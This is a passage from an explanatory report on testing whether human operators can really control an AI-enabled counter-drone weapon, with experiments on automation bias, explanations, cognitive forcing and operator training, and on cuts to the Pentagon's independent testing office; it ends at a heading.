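| Model test | Run the classifier on recorded objects | How many wrong proposals operators will have to catch | Whether anyone catches them |
| Integrated system | Connect the model to the radar, cameras, screen and interceptor | How many seconds remain for a decision, and whether "reject" really stops a launch | Whether a person can use those seconds |
| Trial with representative users | Have trained crews work through simulated attacks in which some labels are wrong | Whether crews notice and correct mistakes, and how hard they have to work | How crews behave when tired, under orders and facing an enemy who adapts |
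| Operational test | Have an ordinary unit defend the base at night and in fog against a team that plays the enemy | Whether control survives realistic conditions | How crews cope with situations nobody staged |

"Representative" users resemble the people who will operate the system in service. The supplier's own engineers would be poor test users because they know the model too well. They might immediately recognise a typical false alarm that a new recruit would approve.

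The first three stages belong mostly to developmental testing and the last to operational testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), explains the difference. Developmental testers help engineers with the design and check that the product meets its technical specification and contract. Operational testers look at tactics and how a force intends to use the product.

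The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, treats human-systems integration (fitting equipment to the people who use it) as critical, along with human–machine teaming and calibrated trust. An operator's trust is calibrated if they rely on the system about as much as its reliability justifies. The guidebook says test results should reach the people still developing the system and its concept of employment, the plan for how a force will use the system. For instance, if crews at the base can check only six proposals in the time available, planners can add a second operator before the crew size is fixed.

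*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a report on a session at a summit in Seoul, notes that trials with people traditionally come late in development, when changes are difficult. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in its acquisition strategies and collect users' views throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the thirteen recommendations in the GAO report, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

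### Why a model's accuracy does not measure control

Helmer and colleagues compare two systems. In the first, the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, but its user struggles to correct the remaining errors. In the second, the AI is right only 90 per cent of the time but works better with its user. The second system may be more reliable overall, despite its less accurate AI.

Suppose the more accurate AI makes 5 errors in every 100 cases and its user catches one in five, so 4 get through. The other AI makes 10 errors, but its user catches four in five, so only 2 get through. A buyer who looked only at the models' accuracy would choose the system that lets twice as many errors through.

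People can also make results worse by overruling a machine that was right. According to Helmer and colleagues, many military systems rest on the assumption that a person will fix the machine's errors, but testers generally do not check this assumption. They also often leave out cases in which a person rejects a correct recommendation.

Helmer and colleagues want testers to treat the human as part of the system under test. They argue that people affect the performance of practically every AI-enabled system, and that operators regularly surprise designers even with equipment without AI. They also give a moral reason for including the user's training, understanding and ability to intervene in tests, which is that armed forces hold the user accountable for the outcome and that accountability depends on all three.

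The main objection to trials with operators is practical, since a trial may have a few dozen participants at best, whereas developers can run a model a million times. People also vary, so the result depends on which crew takes part. But crews will vary in service too, and a system that only the best operators can control is a poor choice to issue to everybody.

The idea of human-centred testing is not yet fully established. Helmer and colleagues polled their audience in Seoul, about a fifth of whom worked mainly on testing. Most agreed that human-centred testing means trying AI systems with human operators before use, but more disagreed than agreed that it includes measuring human performance with those systems.

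### Measures of control

A useful measure compares what happens with the operator to what would have happened without one. Suppose testers replay an ordinary month at the base, with 50 hostile drones and 950 harmless objects, once for the machine alone and once for each of two crews:

| Result | Machine alone | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals stopped, out of 38 | 0 | 34 | 37 |
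| Correct proposals rejected, out of 48 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Harmless objects shot at | 38 | 4 | 1 |
| Hostile drones let through, out of 50 | 2 | 4 | 17 |

Crew B catches more of the machine's errors but lets a third of the drones through, mostly because it rejects so many correct recommendations. The share of wrong recommendations a crew catches is therefore informative only alongside the share of correct ones it rejects. Another crew whose results matched the machine's would have had only nominal control.

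Testers need enough wrong recommendations to measure how well a crew notices them, and a good model produces few. Testers can plant some, as long as these look like mistakes the model really makes and the crew does not know how many to expect. Laboratory studies of automation bias suggest that people who rarely see a machine fail are slower to notice when it does, so a crew that sees ten planted errors in an hour may perform much better than it would with one a week.

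Time to intervene runs from when the wrong label appears to when the system stops. Testers should report the slow cases as well as the average. If operators at the base usually need 15 seconds but one in twenty needs 100, that operator runs out of time even when a single drone approaches, because only 90 seconds are available.

Measuring workload shows how close operators are to their limit. Testers often use questionnaires such as NASA's Task Load Index, which asks people to rate things like mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They can also track operators' eyes, or give operators a small extra task and see when they start to neglect it. Two crews may both catch 34 of 38 errors, one comfortably and the other at its limit, and only the first is likely to cope if the number of drones doubles.

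A test that asks operators to predict the model's labels needs plenty of flagged and borderline objects. The model flags only 86 of the 1,000 objects in an ordinary month, so an operator who always answered "harmless" would be right 91 per cent of the time without understanding the model. The test also needs many objects in total, because an operator who is right about 17 of 20 may have a true success rate anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent.

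### Two trials with people in the system

In 2020, a program from a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, beat an experienced fighter pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. DARPA then put AI programs into a real aircraft with a test pilot on board who could switch them off. According to Josh Wallin of the think tank CNAS, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, many of the new manoeuvres that had impressed people in the simulator made the pilots shut off the AI and end the test.

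The account is second-hand and does not give the number of interruptions, so it does not show how often the pilots were right to intervene. It does show that the pilots would not accept behaviour that won simulated fights. The developers could find and work on this problem only once the pilots and the program were in the same aircraft. They kept changing the software between flights, and DARPA announced in 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to switch off the AI during the real dogfights that followed.

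In a much larger medical trial, the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard arrangement, two radiologists read every image. In the other, software rated the risk in each image and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those rated highest in risk.

The researchers published their main results on detection in 2025. Radiologists who used the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the standard arrangement. The share of false alarms was almost the same, at 1.5 and 1.4 per cent, and the radiologists using the software did 44 per cent fewer readings. In 2026 the researchers added a count of the cancers found between screenings, some of which screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. This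 showed that using the software was not notably worse than the standard arrangement, but not that it was better.

MASAI is good evidence about a whole system because every result reflects the radiologists' decisions. It is weaker evidence about control because the main results do not separate the software's contribution from the radiologists' or show how often the radiologists corrected the software. It also tested only one software product in one country's screening programme. The trial needed a very large number of women because the most important outcome affected fewer than two in every 1,000.

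### How many trials are enough

Weapons testers face the same difficulty, since the failures that matter most should be rare. Suppose the requirement at the base is that a wrong engagement gets past both the model and the operator less than once in 1,000 cases, where a case is one approaching object. With 38 wrong proposals per 1,000 objects, the operator would have to stop more than 37 of them. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the testers would have to run about 3,000 independent cases without a wrong shot.

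If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of getting through one case without a wrong shot would be 0.999. The chance of getting through n independent cases would be 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. The testers want that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so that luck is an unlikely explanation for a perfect record:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

According to the statistical rule of three, the number of trials needed to rule out a given failure rate is about three divided by that rate, provided no failures occur.

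| Wrong shots to rule out | Trials without a failure | Days at 50 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 600 |

Sixty days is enough only if the system fires no wrong shots in 2,995 trials. After a single wrong shot, the testers would need about 4,740 trials in total, or 95 days, to reach the same conclusion. Even a system with a true rate of one wrong shot in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without one.

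The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they are not if the same few people do all of them. An operator who misreads one rescue drone will probably misread the next. Even if the correlation between results from the same person is only 0.01, ten operators who do 300 trials each provide about as much information as 750 independent trials. A perfect record would then show only that the rate is below about 4 in 1,000.

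Longer shifts would not solve this, because with that correlation ten operators can never provide more information than 1,000 independent trials. Forty operators could match 2,995 independent trials, but each would have to complete about 295 trials, or nearly 12,000 in all.

Suppose the supplier updates the model every month. By the time the testers finish their 60 days of testing, the supplier has released two newer versions, so their evidence is already out of date. If the testers switch to each new version as it arrives, they will test several versions without testing any of them enough.

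Even monthly updates may be slow. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine that updates may come within hours or days. He thinks AI that nobody updates during a war will become outdated and the enemy will learn to corrupt it, which could leave a force worse off than with no AI.

### Splitting the test

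Testers can shorten the work by measuring the model and the operators separately. They can run the model on thousands of recorded objects overnight and establish that it wrongly flags 38 in an ordinary month. The operators then need to see only the model's proposals. To keep wrong shots below one in 1,000 objects, they may miss at most one wrong proposal in 38. By the same formula, stopping all of 113 wrong proposals would show with 95 per cent confidence that they meet this limit. If the testers mix in correct proposals in the usual proportion, the operators have to judge about 256 proposals, which takes less than six days at 50 a day.

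A trial with 50 proposals a day fits within a month, but it changes what the crews experience. At the base, they get 86 proposals a month, or about three a day, with hours of boredom in between. An operator who gets 50 a day in a test room stays practised and expects something to happen. The short trial can therefore show whether crews are able to tell a wrong proposal from a right one, but it gives little evidence of whether they would stay attentive through a quiet night shift.

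### Simulation

Simulation is cheap and lets testers stage attacks that would be dangerous or impossible on a range. It works well for the radar, the interceptor and the model, although the dogfighting programs behaved less convincingly outside the simulator. GAO recommends digital twins, virtual copies of a product that engineers keep matched to the real one.

Simulation is much weaker for operators. Helmer and colleagues would like to model how people work with AI, but report that nobody can yet do this in a validated way. Suppose a programmer assumes that the operator at the base catches 95 per cent of wrong proposals. A million simulated months will then give a very precise average of 1.9 wrong shots a month. If real operators catch only 80 per cent, the true average is 7.6, and running the simulation more times will not reveal the mistake.

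Real crews can work in a simulated environment, which lowers the cost of staging attacks but not the cost of the crews. The best use of simulation may be to search thousands of attacks for the few dozen that leave operators the least time or produce the most confusing labels, so that crews can spend their limited hours on those.

### Regression tests

Regression tests are a standard way to check software after a change. Engineers run the new version on a saved collection of cases and look for results that differ from the old version's. Many use a test harness, a set of programs that does this automatically.

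The method can carry some evidence about people over to a new version. Suppose a long trial has shown that fewer than one object in 1,000 leads to a wrong shot. The new version gives the same label as the old one to 1,497 recorded objects out of 1,497. That shows with 95 per cent confidence that the two versions disagree on fewer than 2 objects in 1,000. Even if every disagreement led to a wrong shot, the new rate would still be below 3 in 1,000, provided that the operators, the screen, the timing and the traffic are the same as before. (Two findings with 95 per cent confidence each give at least 90 per cent together.)

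A retrained model will usually differ on more cases than that. The testers can then show crews just the objects whose label has changed, which is far less work than repeating the trial. The testers will still miss any change that does not appear in the labels. A new version may be right as often as before but make stranger mistakes, and a crew that knew the old mistakes would need time to learn the new ones.

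The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), a study for the Pentagon, concludes that test harnesses for AI systems need more research because they must account for human users and for connected AI systems that change over time. Generative AI also needs further work on measures and datasets.

### Limits on permitted change

Under the limits suggested earlier for the base, a new version could enter service without another trial if, among other conditions, it flagged no more than 5 per cent of harmless objects and classified each object within 15 seconds. These limits are only as reliable as the evidence that crews stay in control anywhere within them.

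Test pilots get this kind of evidence by flying a new aircraft at the edges of its permitted speed and height, so that the results also cover the speeds and heights in between. Testers at the base could do something similar by deliberately making the classifier worse until it just meets the limits. Crews would get 48 wrong proposals a month instead of 38, and 85 seconds for a decision instead of 90. If they still stop enough wrong shots, they should also do so with a later version that makes fewer errors and produces labels faster.

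A better model can make operators worse at checking its proposals. If an update cuts the wrong proposals from 38 a month to two, the crew may stop checking and approve both wrong ones. Testers therefore need to try a nearly perfect version as well as the current one. Monthly updates are then much easier to defend, because the evidence covers a range of versions instead of one.

### Testing that continues in service

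Real use provides test cases without anyone having to stage them. Helmer and colleagues, like HFM-330, expect some retesting in the theatre of operations. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for repeated evaluation as a system's abilities grow. Shanahan suggests training people in each unit to test AI, because sending every update back to a central test site would take too long in a war.

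One base encounters 1,000 objects a month, so it would need three months to collect 2,995 cases. Ten bases that used the same version and pooled their results would need about nine days. But somebody would have to establish what each object was, and a failure in this kind of test would be a real shot at the wrong object. A force can reduce the danger by running the new version alongside the old one, without showing its labels to the crew or connecting it to the interceptor. Engineers can then compare the two sets of labels, but they can't learn how a crew would respond to the new ones.

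None of these methods replaces a trial with operators, but together they can keep the results of a long trial valid for longer. The base could run one thorough trial at the limits of the permitted changes, then use regression tests for each monthly update and bring crews back for the cases that differ. It could repeat the thorough trial once a year, or whenever the screen, the crew or the enemy's tactics change. This programme would still take experienced testers months of work.

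### Who does the testing

The armed services run most tests of American weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose Pentagon office is independent of them, oversees the operational tests and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut this office to 30 civilian and 15 military positions. He wrote in the order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons.

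Sources differ on the size of the original staff. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 people, 82 of them civilians. The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The partial recovery was uneven. The land warfare group had 19 positions before the cut and 5 in January 2026, while the cyber assessments group was almost back to its old size.

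The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Part of the drop is harmless, because some programmes finished testing or were cancelled. But the staff who follow individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to follow, or had some in fields they did not know well. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

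AI-enabled weapons may be particularly exposed. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the reorganisation abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast route that skips many of the usual steps in buying weapons. Its staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid legally required operational tests. A counter-drone system like the base's would be a likely candidate for this route because forces need such systems quickly.

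GAO found a higher risk that weapons reach troops with unrecorded shortcomings, but it did not identify a weapon where this had happened. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance because fewer people are looking for such shortcomings, but it is too early to say that the cuts have caused harm.

### Speed and independence

Hegseth explained his reasoning in a speech in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops do not have to fight with too little equipment or get it too late. This argument has some merit. If an update at the base would cut the number of hostile drones that the model misses from two a month to one, delaying it for a 60-day test would let through two more drones, each of which could kill someone.

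Excessive testing can also be wasteful. Wallin wants operators involved early but also worries about the Pentagon being slowed down by process, and would test an AI system for personnel files quite differently from a weapon. GAO acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some of the office's work. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would set up a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The bill would also create a programme to report and analyse AI incidents.

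One reason to use independent testers is that nearly everyone else wants the weapon to pass. The supplier wants to be paid, the programme manager has a schedule to meet, and the service has already told Congress that it needs the money. These interests can affect a trial even when everyone is honest. At the base, a manager under pressure might choose clear weather, the best crew and a day with few birds, each for a sensible reason. An outsider with no stake in the result is more likely to ask for a trial in harder conditions, such as fog.

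In 1986 Congress required live-fire testing by law after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the performance of the Bradley fighting vehicle. CBS News quotes Robert Behler, who led the test office during Donald Trump's first term, as doubting that about 30 people could do everything the law requires of the office. Members of both chambers backed the office in a statement accompanying a defence spending bill. Capaccio of Bloomberg described the statement as a formal warning with no legal force.

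The disagreement is partly about which delays are worthwhile. Independent testers could avoid slowing every update by approving the range of permitted changes, choosing the hardest cases and spot-checking the services' own results. But they need enough people who understand both AI and operators. The National Academies recommended in 2023 that the Air Force appoint a champion for AI testing with extensive experience of human-systems integration. Such people seem to be scarce. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten positions in February 2026.

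Outsiders also have access to less information than before. The test office has long published an annual report on the weapons it oversees, and the 2024 edition ran to about 500 pages. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the office had taken these reports off its public website by August 2026, and readers now need a defence department identity card to see them. A Pentagon official said the office removed the reports because adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from them.

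The office had, however, always been able to leave classified findings out of the public version. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter in which lawmakers called the cuts reckless and asked Hegseth to explain them. An ally considering buying the same system for its own bases has lost a public source on whether American crews could control it.

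## Controlled experiments on interfaces and on the training of personnel

A trial with crews can show that operators at the invented base stop 34 of 38 wrong proposals, but it can't show why. The reason may be the camera picture beside the label, the operators' training, or a run of easy cases. Researchers separate such causes with controlled experiments. They randomly assign people to versions of a task that differ in one respect, such as whether the screen explains the model's label, and compare what each group does when the advice is wrong.

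### How an automation-bias experiment works

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when better evidence contradicts it. To measure it, a researcher needs cases with known answers, advice that is deliberately wrong in some of them, and a record of what people decide without advice.

Suppose two groups of operators judge the same ten difficult objects among many easier ones. The first group works without the model's labels and misjudges two of the ten. The second group sees the labels, which the researcher has made wrong for all ten, and misjudges five. The second group would probably have misjudged two of the objects anyway, so the labels caused about three errors in ten.

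Some researchers instead ask each person for an answer, show the advice and then let the person change the answer. They can then measure how often people who started out wrong accept correct advice, and how often people who started out right resist wrong advice. The tendency to reject good advice from a machine is called algorithm aversion. Committing to an answer first is itself a way to reduce automation bias, so such an experiment may understate that bias in a system that shows its advice straight away.

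Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin distinguish two forms of automation bias in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an operator approves a shot at a rescue drone. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when nobody looks for the two hostile drones that the model misses each month. Most of the experiments below measure errors of commission, which are easier to stage.

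The effect can be large even among professionals. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, but still misjudged more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. The differences between these figures combine the help radiologists got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

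Some of this may have little to do with machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in the same paper, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate regardless of its label. A second operator at the base who announces a wrong identification could therefore mislead a colleague much as the model does.

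Researchers can score an answer only if they know the right one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers must also protect fundamental rights, and that people may disagree about the correct outcome in such cases, such as what counts as fair hiring. It concludes that expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove automation bias under the act. The same difficulty arises with weapons, where an experiment can test whether operators recognise a hostile drone, but not whether they correctly judge expected civilian harm to be excessive.

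### Whether a person improves the result

A person who checks a machine's work should catch errors that the machine would make alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines whether this happens. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI.

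On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

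One of the studies they pooled shows the contrast well, because the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an operator who could not recognise a hostile drone unaided would be poor at checking a model that can. Training operators in the underlying task would then be part of maintaining control, even when a machine performs it.

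Despite these results, a force may have reason to keep the operator even when the model is more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the comparison with people alone can be the right one where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Average accuracy gives all errors equal weight, although shooting at a rescue team's drone is worse than shooting at a goose. An operator who can call the guards has information the model lacks, and so may be better at avoiding the more serious errors.

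### Explanations and signs of confidence

Designers often show operators why the model chose a label or how confident it is. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither feature made a significant difference on average. The results varied widely, so particular designs may still work, but a buyer has no reason to assume that showing an explanation improves control.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) offers a likely reason. Checking an explanation takes effort, so people rely instead on a general impression of the AI's competence. The presence of an explanation can improve that impression, whatever its content.

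Medical experiments fit this account. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

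Citations can also make people more likely to accept a model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on medical questions. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent unaided to 82.6 per cent with a language model. The physicians also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer. When they found a supporting source, they adopted correct advice in 77 per cent of the cases where they had been wrong, compared with 34 per cent when they found none. But they resisted wrong advice in only 35 per cent of the cases where they had been right, compared with 92 per cent when they found no supporting source.

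The researchers did not randomly assign supporting citations, so answers with good citations may have differed in other ways. Still, the drop is large enough to be a concern for the base, where a buyer might require every line of a radio summary to link to the original message. The links help operators who open them, but may make it easier to mislead those who treat the presence of a link as proof.

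*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) reports that earlier research found advice on what to do biases decisions more than a description of the evidence does. The base's screen could show "small propellers, steady course, no transponder signal" instead of "shoot down". Operators would then have to draw the conclusion themselves, which takes longer.

One display did better in a recent trial with professionals. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports on 72 physicians with training in AI, who each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. The ratings came from three language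 models from different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Such a light helps people decide where to spend their effort. Suppose the base adds a second classifier trained on different data, and the screen shows amber when the two classifiers give different results. If twelve drones arrive together and three are marked amber, the operator can spend 15 seconds on each of those and 5 seconds on each of the other nine, which uses the 90 seconds available.

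However, the operator would have little real control over the nine, and a green light could make a wrong label more convincing. A wrong label would get a green light whenever both classifiers made the same mistake, perhaps because neither had been trained on enough examples of rescue drones. The trial also introduced the accuracy figure and the lights together, so it is unclear which of them helped, and the lower end of the confidence interval is consistent with a very small benefit.

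### Making people think before they see the advice

A designer can make it harder to accept advice without thinking, instead of giving people more to read. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them on 199 online workers in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals.

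Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation and, in one version, a statement of confidence when the AI was unsure. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to request it. A further group worked without AI. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, the groups performed like this:

| Group | Right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Another wrong choice |
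|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | | 51% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Forced to think first | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Forcing people to think made them follow wrong suggestions a quarter less often, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. They were still right only about half as often as people who saw no suggestion. On the full task, which included the replacement, the reduction in reliance was not statistically significant. The three forcing methods did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a delay over an initial decision.

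Across all meals, the two AI-assisted groups chose the right ingredient about equally often, 57 per cent of the time with forced thinking and 56 per cent without. Since forced thinking helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt slightly when the AI was right. The averages imply that people then chose correctly roughly 67 per cent of the time with forced thinking and 72 per cent without. Designers who force people to think may therefore lead them to accept less wrong advice but reject more good advice, which is worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice does more harm.

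The participants also found the forced versions more complex, rating them 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 for the simple explanations. They generally handled the AI's mistakes worst when using the systems they trusted and liked most. A buyer who chose a screen based on operators' preferences could therefore pick the one that controls errors least well. But operators who dislike a screen may find ways around it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

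Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit was uneven when they divided participants by how much they enjoy demanding mental work. On the full task, forced thinking raised the success rate when the AI was wrong from 2 to 11 per cent among those who enjoy such work. Among the others, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent was not statistically significant. A force that tested the screen only on volunteers who enjoy such work would overestimate its value for everyone else.

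Evidence from professionals is less clear on whether AI advice should come before or after their own judgement. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared giving physicians the AI's opinion first with giving it after they had formed their own. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

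A forced delay would be hard to fit into the time the base has. If each proposal appeared 30 seconds late, an operator facing a single drone would still have 60 of the original 90 seconds, but an operator facing six at once could check only four of them instead of all six. It would take less time to show the camera picture as soon as the radar detects an object and ask for the operator's judgment during the 10 seconds that the model needs anyway.

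If the screen showed only the objects that the model later flagged, operators would soon realise that a proposal followed every picture. To prevent this, they would have to judge all 1,000 objects in a month instead of 86. At 15 seconds each, that would take 4 hours and 10 minutes instead of about 22 minutes, and would interrupt them 33 times a day instead of three. It would also give them a chance to spot the two hostile drones that the model misses.

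### Controls for intervening and undoing

An operator who notices an error must also be able to correct it, and the effort this takes affects how often people do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If approval at the base takes one click and rejection requires choosing a reason from a menu, the screen design favours approval before the operator has looked at anything. Requiring the same number of actions for both would take very little effort.

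*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) classifies the ways people can intervene in a system without shutting it down. In decisions about single cases, they can reject or modify a result, change the data or thresholds behind it, or try out a change to see what would happen. They can pause a continuous process or take it over for a while. At the base, this might mean rejecting a proposal, correcting its label, or raising the model's threshold until the fog clears.

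In Herrmann's account, every intervention is temporary. The automation resumes after a set time or event, and the interface makes this clear, so users cannot forget to switch it back. This would keep the next shift at the base from inheriting a threshold that suited last night's fog. It is also dangerous if the fog lasts longer than expected, so the screen should prompt the operator before the change expires. Herrmann argues from literature and practical examples, and an experiment is still needed to measure whether people intervene sooner or more accurately.

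Nobody can undo a weapon's hit, so the nearest equivalent to an undo button is a short delay between approval and launch, during which the operator can cancel. A five-second delay would reduce the time for judgment from 90 seconds to 85, but the operator could use those five seconds to start the next check. The delay helps only if new information arrives or the operator reconsiders, and an operator who has already moved on to another drone may neither notice new information nor reconsider.

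### Whether overseers correct discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the assumption in EU law that human oversight can prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

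The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to decide alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and against Italian applicants. Neither the warning nor the explanation, which openly showed the effect of gender, stopped this.

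Yet the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The two findings are compatible, because a system can still slightly influence each decision made by people who often ignore it.

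People can hardly notice a small influence of this kind on their own decisions. Suppose overseers choose between 1,000 pairs of equally qualified men and women, and an AI raises the share of men they choose from 50 to 55 per cent. Fifty women miss out on a job as a result, but an overseer who sees only twelve pairs could not detect the pattern, so someone has to combine the decisions of many overseers. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

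In interviews, 13 of the participants said they saw themselves as representatives of their employer and put its interests above their own view of fairness, which is another reason individual oversight may fail. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Operators at the base may need the same guidance, since they cannot know from an order to "use judgment" whether a doubtful camera picture is reason enough to reject a proposal.

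### Instruction about a system's limits

A full course of instruction might do more than the very short warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

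*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment in which 44 physicians, randomly divided into two groups, had 75 minutes for six written cases. One group could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The second group's rate of correct first-choice diagnoses was 18.3 points lower, also after adjustment.

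Only half of the recommendations contained errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other half, the average drop of 14 points implies a drop of about 28 points in the cases where the advice was wrong. Their average fell even though they had received twenty hours of instruction.

The trial had no untrained group, so its result does not show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 20 points, or only 14. The trial also had no third group working without the chatbot, so part of the difference is help that the second group missed rather than harm it suffered. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to assign physicians to take it or not and then give both groups the same flawed advice.

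### Practice in which the system fails

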